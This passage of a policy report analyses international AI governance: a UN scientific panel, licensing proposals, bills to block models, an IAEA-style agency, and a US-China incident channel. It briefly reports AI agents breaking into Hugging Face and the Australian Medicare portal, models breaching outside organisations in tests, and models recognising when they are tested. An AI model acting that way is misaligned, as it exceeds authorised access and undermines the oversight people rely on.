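Requiring consensus causes a different kind of delay. Ressa said the panel had deliberately been cautious and required broad scientific agreement before it included a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This protects the panel's reputation, but experts usually disagree about the newest dangers. Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel had smoothed over disagreements it was required by its mandate to document, and suggested printing competing views with a stated level of confidence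 for each. The IPCC has long done something similar with its uncertainty scale, on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Copying that scale would also save time, because experts could record a disagreement without resolving it first.

Some findings also stay useful much longer than others. The panel's chart of test scores ended in the spring of 2026 and was soon out of date. Its conclusion that nobody can guarantee an agent will obey lasted better, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face later the same month. A yearly report can serve governments well on questions whose answers last, such as whether a method of control works, and they can get the latest scores elsewhere.

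### Whether two bodies are one too many

The UN says its panel fills a gap left by other bodies, and contrasts it with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". This gives too little credit to the Safety Report, which had appeared in two full editions, an interim edition and two updates before the panel first met.

The two bodies overlap considerably on frontier risks. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other. The panel took the phrase "evidence dilemma" from the Safety Report, repeated its concern about models that recognise when they are being tested, and cited the 2026 edition for several claims, including that AI reached gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad earlier than many experts had predicted. Tucker and colleagues thought the panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophe reflected the research interests of its most prominent members, and that the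 panel gave too little attention to the harm existing systems already do.

The two differ more in scope and in whom they represent. The Safety Report is about the dangers of general-purpose models and ways to limit them. The panel also covers farming, schools, languages and the lack of computing power in poor countries, and its members include scientists from Burkina Faso, Uganda and other countries that were not at Bletchley. A government that distrusts a report run from London may accept one from the UN.

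A second body is also useful in case one of them ends. The General Assembly may let the panel lapse, and the Safety Report depends on continued support from Britain and from whichever country hosts the next summit. It would be sensible for the panel to cite the Safety Report on frontier models and spend its own time on other subjects. It has cited the report but has not yet focused its own work on those subjects. The panel's next annual report is due before a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

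### Easy to agree on, easy to ignore

None of the summit texts cites a particular finding and promises to act on it. The Seoul ministers came closest when, immediately after noting the interim report, they acknowledged a need to gather more data on some risks and to turn shared understanding into "proactive measures". By these they meant the threshold proposals, which never appeared. Outside these texts, the report and policy are at least connected through Bengio, who chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

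That weak link to policy helps explain why governments found assessment so easy to accept. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) points out that managing AI's risks involves many actors with different interests, values and perceptions. An expert report requires very little of any of them. As with the Bletchley Declaration, China and the United States could support one without accepting new constraints, and a country with no AI industry would receive expertise it could not afford to build. Governments that thought the danger exaggerated could hope the experts would agree with them. Governments also left out line-by-line approval, so they did not have to endorse the result.

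American diplomats, however, opposed the appointments to the UN panel as an overreach by the organisation, even though the panel cannot regulate anyone.

When the panel's report came out, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). He could give that advice because the panel's ban on prescribing policy does not apply to him. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, when governments were about to negotiate a climate treaty, which they signed two years later. No comparable negotiation was about to begin when either of the AI reports came out.

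## Licensing, which no text adopted

Licensing would restrict AI companies far more than an expert report does. A developer could not release a model, and perhaps could not even train one, until a public authority permitted it.

### The proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* described this as the centrepiece of his testimony, and noted that the senators, who usually give technology executives a hard time, listened respectfully.

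Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, endorsed Altman's call the following week. Microsoft's *Governing AI* contains a more detailed scheme, with licences for data centres as well as models.

In July, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) argued more cautiously in *Frontier AI Regulation* that licensing made sense only for the highest-risk activities, and only where other rules looked inadequate. They warned that applying it to the models of the day could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They also cited a January 2022 American poll in which 52% of respondents supported official approval of certain AI systems before release.

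On 8 September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for a law, with licensing as its first item. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy (2023). In October 2026 Congress had still not passed a federal AI law (The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). Altman's emphasis had changed by May 2025, when he gave Senate testimony that Fortune (2025) called "worlds away" from what he had said two years earlier.

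All four proposals came out before the G7 published its code in October 2023, so the people who negotiated the five sets of texts almost certainly knew of the idea.

### How a licence for a model would work

None of the four proposals is complete, but together they cover most of the steps a developer would go through.

1. *Finding out whether it must apply.* Microsoft suggested starting with a compute threshold and soon replacing it with one based on capabilities. The senators gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence, and added models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, whatever their size.
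2. *Getting permission to train.* The developer would notify the authority of a large training run, assess the risks in advance and show that it could protect the model from thieves. Anderljung and colleagues favoured considering this earlier stage because someone can steal a model before its release, and because companies often use new models internally first.
3. *Getting permission to release.* The developer would submit tests for dangerous capabilities, including tests by outside experts, and evidence that the model does what its users intend. The authority could audit the company before deciding.
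4. *Keeping the licence.* The developer would monitor the model and report incidents. Under Microsoft's scheme it would also have to run the model in a licensed data centre, whose operator might have to check who the customers are, as banks do to prevent money laundering.
5. *Losing it.* The authority could revoke the licence of a developer that broke the conditions, as European supervisors can with a bank.

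None of the proposals specifies how often a model may help with a weapon, or escape its instructions, and still receive a licence.

Medicines and nuclear plants show how much an authority normally settles before it can say yes or no.

| | New medicine in the US | Nuclear power plant in the US | AI model, as proposed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission during development | The regulator has 30 days to stop a first trial on people | The operator needs a permit before construction | A licence to train, in some proposals |
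| Main evidence | Trials showing that the drug is safe and works for a stated use | A safety analysis of the design and the site | Risk assessments and tests for dangerous capabilities |
| What the permission covers | One product, for stated uses | One reactor at one site, at first for up to 40 years | Unsettled: the company, the model or both |
| Withdrawal | The regulator can withdraw approval | The regulator can suspend or revoke the licence | The agency can revoke the licence |

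A medicines regulator can weigh a drug's side effects against its benefit to patients with a particular disease, but a general-purpose model has no single use against which to weigh its risks. A reactor is easier to control than a model because nobody can copy it and carry it abroad. Anderljung and colleagues compare models to dangerous germs and toxins, which are regulated under an American programme that is less familiar but fits better. Laboratories that hold them must register, follow handling rules, allow inspections, and accept security checks on people with access. Germs, like model weights, are easy to reproduce once somebody has a sample, so the programme controls possession as well as sale.

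### Missing from all five sets of texts

The nearest wording in each set of texts stops well short of a licence:

- *Hiroshima:* the G7 called releasing a model with "substantial risks" "not acceptable", but left developers to judge the risks.
- *Bletchley:* governments gave developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, without requiring anyone's consent.
- *Council of Europe:* states must "assess the need" for a ban on certain uses.
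- *Seoul:* ministers recognised "our role to establish frameworks", and companies promised to stop at thresholds they set themselves.
- *Paris:* governments mentioned "audit" as a subject for technical assistance.

No public draft appears to contain a licensing clause that negotiators later removed, and no government appears to have said publicly that it refused one. Without such evidence, the absence of licensing from the adopted texts does not prove that governments considered it and turned it down.

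The best evidence of reluctance comes from Britain. A week before Bletchley, Rishi Sunak asked how governments could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He was postponing AI legislation in general, including any licensing, but he expected binding rules eventually. The G7 similarly described its code as a stopgap until governments developed firmer rules. The Council of Europe's negotiators weakened a clause on bans, but that clause would not have required developers to ask permission. At Paris, J.D. Vance attacked excessive regulation, but he was explaining American policy in general, and the United States did not sign the statement.

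The texts' legal form also partly explains why none adopted licensing. A licence needs a legal basis, and four of the five sets of texts have no legal force. Only the Council of Europe convention could have obliged states to license models. It still permits licensing, since a government could choose it as its way of managing risks under Article 16.

### Objections and replies

Altman and Microsoft were asking for rules that OpenAI and Microsoft could afford to follow, which is a good reason to examine the proposal closely. A licence requires lawyers, testers and secure premises, which a firm with ten employees cannot afford. Microsoft also rents out computing power, so its scheme might have pushed small developers to rent from Microsoft or one of a few licensed rivals. Microsoft anticipated this objection and said that developers would have several suppliers and could run their own data centres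 if they met the standards.

Companies can also capture a regulator that depends on them for expertise. The senators wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's staff, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested a waiting period before former regulators could work for companies they had supervised. They also proposed subsidies for smaller developers. A high threshold seems simpler, because a firm that doesn't need to apply bears no cost. Anthropic's proposed rules of June 2026, which do not include a licence, would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). However, a high threshold would exempt a small company even if its model were dangerous.

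Licensing would probably harm open models most. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot monitor everyone who runs the model or confine it to licensed data centres, so it could not meet Microsoft's conditions. An authority could not recall the copies after revoking a licence. Some supporters wanted this result. Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, said in testimony quoted by Anderljung and colleagues that tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world".

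Microsoft answered that licensing would apply only to a few highly capable models. Open models trail closed ones by only months, so most would stay exempt only if the threshold kept rising. Anderljung and colleagues would count a capability as dangerous only if it made harm significantly easier to cause than it already is. By that test, an open model might not count as dangerous if it matched models anyone could already download, but it might if it matched a closed model and lacked that model's filters.

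Even a regulator free from capture would need a basis for its decisions. Anderljung and colleagues wanted tests to be standardised, objective and strongly indicative of danger, but conceded that existing tests lacked many of these qualities. Lorica, who is sceptical of new regulation, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough. Several proposals would pause AI that improves itself, but Lorica doubts that anyone could define this clearly enough to say whether it includes a coding agent that speeds up a company's training software.

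Licensing could start with conditions that an inspector can already check, such as whether a company guards its weights, keeps a register of incidents and assesses risks before training. Checking these does not require knowing exactly how dangerous the finished model will be. A licence to train is therefore more practical for now than a licence to release, although it intervenes earlier in a company's work. An authority that had to rule on releases today would have to approve nearly everything or refuse on grounds it could not explain. Better tests would change this, as they would change the case for a veto over testing.

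Governments want to keep control of their own regulation. At Bletchley they reserved the right to classify risks according to "national circumstances". Licensing can leave that right in place. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the country where an aircraft is registered issues its certificate of airworthiness, and other members recognise it if it meets minimum international standards. An AI treaty could likewise have required each state to license its own developers. But countries without a frontier developer would then depend on decisions made in Washington or Beijing, and a strict country would gain little if a lax one licensed the same kind of model. Microsoft noted that moving weights across borders was "currently trivial", and concluded that national rules alone would not be enough.

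### What laws and promises have added since

Governments have since adopted several powers and duties that a licensing regime would also include. None of them makes a developer wait for permission.

| Measure | What it adds | Permission before release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, powers from August 2026 | The European Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | No |
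| Illinois law, audits from 2028 | Frontier developers must have an independent audit every year | No |
| California law | The state will designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies promised internal controls and an external auditor | No, and the accord is voluntary |

The EU's power is the strongest of the four. A developer that ignores the Commission risks a fine, and losing the European market would cost any large company a great deal. The Commission can withdraw a model from the market, as a licensing authority could, but it does not have to approve the model before release. The developer of a model above the compute threshold only has to notify the Commission and can release the model without waiting for an answer.

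In Illinois, a private auditor checks the company. Tam, in *United States*, describes the annual audits as compliance checks, so they follow a fixed schedule rather than taking place whenever a new model is ready. California officially approves the people who check models, as Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. This makes it harder for a developer to pick a sympathetic but unqualified auditor, though the developer itself remains unlicensed. The White House accord provides for an auditor but sets no legal penalty for ignoring one.

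The American government came closer to licensing by using a law written for other purposes. Under export controls, a company normally needs a licence to send a controlled product abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used these controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two of its newest models. Access stopped on 12 June, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that informal negotiations settled the matter, and cite two legal scholars who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

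The administration's plans for voluntary reviews before release raised similar doubts. In July, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was unclear how the reviews would work and whether they were truly voluntary. A licensing law would at least have to specify both publicly.

### Bills that would block a model

Several American proposals of 2026 would let the government stop a model without making every developer apply for a license first. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models and let the company challenge the decision in court. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would also let the government halt deployment. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under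 new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that another bill would require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

Anthropic set a higher bar for blocking a model in the draft bill it showed to lawmakers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* says the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart,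 other critics doubted that anyone would ever use a power with such strict conditions, and Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

Blocking and licensing lead to different results when a model's danger is uncertain. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level. A licensing requirement would have kept the model off the market until OpenAI resolved that doubt. To block the model under Anthropic's draft, the government would have had to show a judge that disaster was imminent, and "cannot rule out" would hardly have been enough.

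An opinion article in Common Dreams, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, gives the best reason for preferring the licence. Insurance and lawsuits assume that a company can pay for harm afterwards, and nobody can pay for a catastrophe. That argument applies to a handful of models at most. The delay would also keep useful models from people who could benefit, including those who fix security flaws.

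### Licensing returns in Congress

Licensing proposals reappeared in the autumn of 2026. On 1 October Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, published a framework that would require every AI company to hold a public charter, modeled on those of national banks. Under the terms reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would handle smaller companies. Charters would need renewal every ten years. High-risk systems would also have to be proven safe in isolated government facilities and receive federal approval before release.

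Jayapal's framework would license both the company and the product, which goes much further than anything proposed in 2023. It would also keep chartered companies out of search and social media, and put a union representative on their boards. Some of these rules have little to do with whether a model is dangerous, and they give people who might accept a safety licence other reasons to oppose the framework. The framework does not define "AI company", and at the end of November Jayapal had not turned it into a bill.

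Two other Democrats proposed something close to a licence. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would keep covered models off the market until an independent audit confirmed that they met federal standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026). Permission to release a model would therefore come from an auditor. Representative Ro Khanna announced a bill in late September that would create a new agency and criminal penalties for anyone who knowingly deploys "an unauthorized system", according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. The phrase implies that somebody would have to authorise systems, though the article does not explain how.

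Some industry leaders prefer a body like FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one in the summer, and Altman praised the idea. Brokers generally have to join FINRA before they may deal with the public, so a compulsory version for AI could amount to a licence run by the industry. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces federal laws and answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. There are no equivalent laws or agency for AI, and the two want Congress to create an expert agency first.

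The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) give them at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, and report that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He could veto a licensing law, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses.

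## An international agency, which no text created

A licence issued in Washington would not bind a developer in Shanghai. The usual answer is an international agency, a standing body of governments with its own staff and powers such as inspection. People were proposing one for AI months before the first of the five sets of texts, but none of the texts created one.

### The proposals

On 22 May 2023, six days after Sam Altman recommended licensing to the US Senate, he and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a short post, *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI far beyond human ability. This counterpart to the nuclear inspectorate would have authority over any project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety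 standards, and restrict how widely they released a model. Tracking chips and electricity use would help it find these projects.

The post also proposed limits on the agency. Projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits, and each country would decide for itself what an AI may say. Companies would first adopt some of the agency's likely rules voluntarily, then individual countries would put them into law, and the agency itself would come last. The first two steps have partly happened since, through the companies' promises at Seoul and the laws in Europe and California.

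UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea on 12 June 2023, saying he would favour an agency "inspired by what the International Agency of Atomic Energy is today", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). UN News' *Guterres calls for AI ‘that bridges divides’, rather than pushing us apart* (2023) reports that at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, which the UK convened five weeks later, he welcomed calls for a new UN body and gave three possible models: the IAEA, the UN's civil aviation organisation and the climate panel. Of these, only the climate panel now has a close AI counterpart.

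Robert Trager and colleagues worked out a different design in August 2023, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They took their models from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering, where international bodies mostly check governments and leave companies to their own national regulators:

- *Aviation.* The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country supervises its airlines. The United States makes its own assessments against the same standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add American routes.
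- *Shipping.* The International Maritime Organization adopts safety rules, and a port can detain a foreign ship that breaks them.
- *Financial crime.* The Financial Action Task Force reviews countries' laws and publishes lists of those that fall short. Banks elsewhere then treat customers from listed countries with more suspicion, which costs those countries money.

Under the design, an International AI Organisation would certify countries whose rules and enforcement met a minimum standard. Members could refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The auditors would examine regulators, so a developer's secrets could stay in its own country. The import ban is the weak part, because a customs officer cannot tell whether someone used an uncertified model to design a car door. A ban on chip sales would be easier to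 apply, though only the few countries that make advanced chips and the equipment to produce them could impose it.

### What gives the IAEA its force

The IAEA depends on five things, and AI offers an equivalent for some of them.

| Element | At the IAEA | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A treaty in force since 1957 provides for a board, a staff and a budget | Governments could write one |
| Safeguards agreements | Each state agrees to declare its nuclear material and admit inspectors | The United States and China would have to agree |
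| Countable material | Inspectors treat 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb | Inspectors could count chips but not copies of a model |
| Inspectors | They weigh material, take samples, and install seals and cameras | National testing institutes have some of the skills |
| Referral | The board reports violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions | The United States and China could veto any action |

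Counting chips would reveal more than it might seem. Suppose a treaty required governments to declare any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure in President Biden's former reporting rule. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip in 2024, manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a large run, so the work required is:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

That is about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 45 megawatts, as much as a town uses. A cheat could use a tenth of the chips, but the run would take two and a half years, and the model would be out of date before it was finished. Newer chips and better training methods reduce these numbers, so the agency would have to keep lowering its threshold.

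A finished model is harder to account for. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 200 billion parameters take up 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and a single server can run them. Nuclear accounting works because missing plutonium leaves a measurable shortfall, but copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place. Inspectors also couldn't tell by looking at a chip whether it had spent the past month training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, so they would need reliable records of its use as well as its location.

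An agency could therefore plausibly police the largest training runs, but not who has the resulting models. This fits OpenAI's proposal fairly well, since the post concerned only the most powerful projects. But the agency would do little about a terrorist with a downloaded model, the danger that worried the ministers at Seoul.

The safeguards agreements are a bigger obstacle to copying the IAEA than the chips are. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers only volunteer some civilian sites. In AI, the countries that most need inspection are the two leaders, the United States and China. An "IAEA for AI" would have to inspect the governments best able to refuse, which the IAEA has never had to do to the same extent.

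The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent on this point. Its inspectors visit private factories in the United States and China under the same rules as everywhere else. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the inspectorate, argue from the record on nuclear weapons and infectious diseases that governments can manage global dangers, and call on them to do the same for AI. One weakness of the convention is that no government has ever used its right to demand a surprise inspection of another member it suspects, probably for fear of what the other would demand in return.

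Referral to the Security Council has worked against weaker states. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. Neither the United States nor China would allow the Council to impose sanctions on it.

The IAEA has had failures. When OpenAI made its proposal, Quartz noted that North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors and gave up its membership in 1994. In 2019 the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, said budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology were making it hard to keep up with inspections. An AI agency would find this even harder, since it would have to match the salaries paid by the companies it inspected.

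### How the five texts did without one

Each set of texts gives the follow-up work to a body that already existed, or to a new one that cannot compel anybody:

| Text | Where the work went |
|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | The OECD, which collects companies' answers to a questionnaire |
| Bletchley Declaration | "Existing" forums and another summit |
| Council of Europe convention | A conference of the parties, whose recommendations do not bind |
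| Seoul documents | A network of national safety institutes |
| Paris statement | Observatories, and a panel and a dialogue at the UN |

Governments said little in public about why they chose this. At Paris they wanted to align their efforts while "avoiding duplication", which is an argument against any new body whose work might overlap with an existing one. The chairmen of the Paris working group on governance, Singh and Verdier, wanted first to settle what needed governing. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, president of the UN General Assembly until September 2026, told an audience in Geneva that agreement among the UN's 193 members was "almost impossible". She added, "We would never be able to build this again," which suggests she doubted that a new organisation with comparable reach could be created.

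The rest is inference. Governments that insisted at Bletchley on classifying risks by "national circumstances" were unlikely to want foreign inspectors in their companies' data centres. An agency also needs a budget, a headquarters and voting rules, and any of these would be hard to settle at a two-day summit.

The lack of a treaty explains less here than it did for licensing. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force without a treaty at its 1989 summit in Paris, and the task force has since persuaded most governments to change their laws. In 2023 the G7 could have set up a similar body to review how its members supervised AI developers, but it issued a code for companies instead.

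### The UN's advisers say "not yet"

The UN advisory body that Guterres promised in June 2023 to appoint published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. The report recommends a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network to train officials, a global fund, a framework for data, and a small AI office within the UN's staff. It discusses an agency only in a closing section on institutional models, under a heading phrased as a question.

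The advisers did not recommend an agency for the time being, but they considered whether the world might need stronger governance as AI advanced, according to techUK (2024), a British industry association. Jimena Viveros Álvarez, one of the advisers, stressed the word "yet" when she discussed an agency with enforcement powers in Silicon Republic's *UN AI body*. The advisers thought governments might have to consider an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

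This was a sensible position in 2024, but the advisers did not say how serious the risks had to become or who would decide. Supporters of an agency therefore cannot point to an event that meets the condition. The AI companies' thresholds are also vague, but they at least describe capabilities somebody can test for.

Governments then adopted the least demanding recommendations. The panel and the dialogue both exist, but the fund did not exist when the dialogue first met in July 2026. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that Baerbock said then that the fund would carry over into the General Assembly session beginning in September, and that it was too early to discuss figures.

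### Geneva and Shanghai

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by three legal scholars, describes it as the first forum on the subject open to every country under a General Assembly mandate. The Dialogue replaces no existing process, and it meets next in New York in May 2027.

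Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chaired the meeting, had hoped it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference that founded the UN. Guterres called for a global governance mechanism at the opening, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). But the three scholars found very little in the participants' statements about which forum should stop AI from becoming a danger to peace or security. They thought access to the technology was the theme most likely to produce commitments.

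The consultations before the meeting are further evidence of this. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Most governments have no frontier developer to supervise, and they want trained staff and computing power before inspectors. Any agency that needs their votes will have to offer some staff training or computing power.

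China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva meeting closed. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders, and describes the organisation as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

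On paper, the World AI Cooperation Organization is the nearest thing to an international agency for AI. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai that aims to promote cooperation and ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The published aims mention no inspections, binding standards or reporting duties. Of the founders named in press reports, only China has companies near the frontier, so even if these members gave the organisation inspection powers, it would be a Chinese-hosted body inspecting Chinese companies.

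Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had announced in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But a rival institution makes a universal agency less likely, because governments that have joined one organisation have less reason to fund another. The Shanghai agreement also shows that governments can found an organisation within a year when it imposes almost no obligations on them.

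### Calls for an agency after the 2026 incidents

Altman raised the idea again in February 2026, telling the New Delhi summit that the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate AI. In September he and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Security Council. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, and Anthropic's models had breached outside organisations during tests. An Associated Press report, reposted in Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026), described the heads of AI companies as pleading with the UN to save the world "by somehow regulating" their technology.

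The UN Security Council can create an inspectorate without a treaty, as it did in 1991 to dismantle Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, but only if none of its five permanent members vetoes the decision.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination at the UN that week but said in *Statement* (2026) that the urgency required practical solutions. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns against superintelligence, argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should ban it outright and not wait for another warning shot. A ban would still require an agency. OpenAI's founders had written in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which somebody would have to run.

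About 400 scientists made a narrower proposal in an open letter in October 2026. According to a report, they proposed an international body that would set standards for containing models capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious security incidents, which it would eventually make public. They also wanted frontier models kept off external networks at first. The body would have a clear task and would not need to judge how dangerous every model is, but it would still depend on national governments to make companies report incidents. Even the EU, the government with the most AI law, was not asking for a new institution. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days before the letter that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

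President Trump ruled out an international agency. He told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He also said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said the day before that it was "past time" for international frameworks. China's president, Xi Jinping, called for cooperation on safe AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

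### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

The United States has been more willing to deal with China directly. Officials from the two countries held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed technological risks and global governance, and the Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry, according to *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

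In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry listed both in its account of the summit. In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. China had no part in the testing agreement of 2 November 2023 at Bletchley, so the dialogue could bring it into government-level discussion of testing for the first time.

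Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel could work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other, and appoint technical staff to handle the messages. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country was a likely reason to use the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

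Action 4 of the Hiroshima code lacks these parts. If the two governments supply them, the country with most of the frontier developers and its main rival will have a working reporting system, which the G7 did not manage to create. But the channel would serve only those two governments. Australia, whose portal an American company's agent entered, would have no right to receive information through it.

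The talks in Shenzhen did not create an agency. China's account promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Days earlier, Washington had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI technology. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new curbs on chips among the threats to the two countries' détente. The curbs also make an agency harder to create. Chips are the one thing inspectors could count, and the United States already controls who may buy the best of them. If it accepted an agency, it would be giving an international body a say over its main instrument against China.

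### Is it too early, or already late?

The strongest case for an agency starts with mistrust between the United States and China. Leaders of both countries say AI should stay under human control, but neither country can safely slow down on the other's word. An inspector trusted by both could confirm that a large data centre was not training a forbidden model. Without such confirmation, any agreement to hold back would be fragile. The other part of the case is that a model can harm countries that did not build, test or approve it. At present, those countries learn about the danger when the developer or the developer's government chooses to tell them.

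However, inspectors need a rule to enforce, and there isn't one. The IAEA's inspectors look for missing material, but an AI inspector who found a large and well-guarded training run would have no agreed basis for objecting to it. An agency created now would probably spend its first years negotiating standards, which the network of safety institutes is already trying to do less formally. The agency might also entrench the leading developers. Small projects would be exempt under OpenAI's threshold, but any challenger that grew large enough to compete would need the agency's approval.

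International control of nuclear technology developed slowly, although supporters of an international AI agency often cite the IAEA as proof that governments can act in time. The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. President Eisenhower proposed an agency in December 1953, mainly to share civilian nuclear technology, and it opened in 1957. The treaty that obliged states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material took effect only in 1970. Inspectors got a stronger legal basis for looking beyond declared sites in 1997, after Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them.

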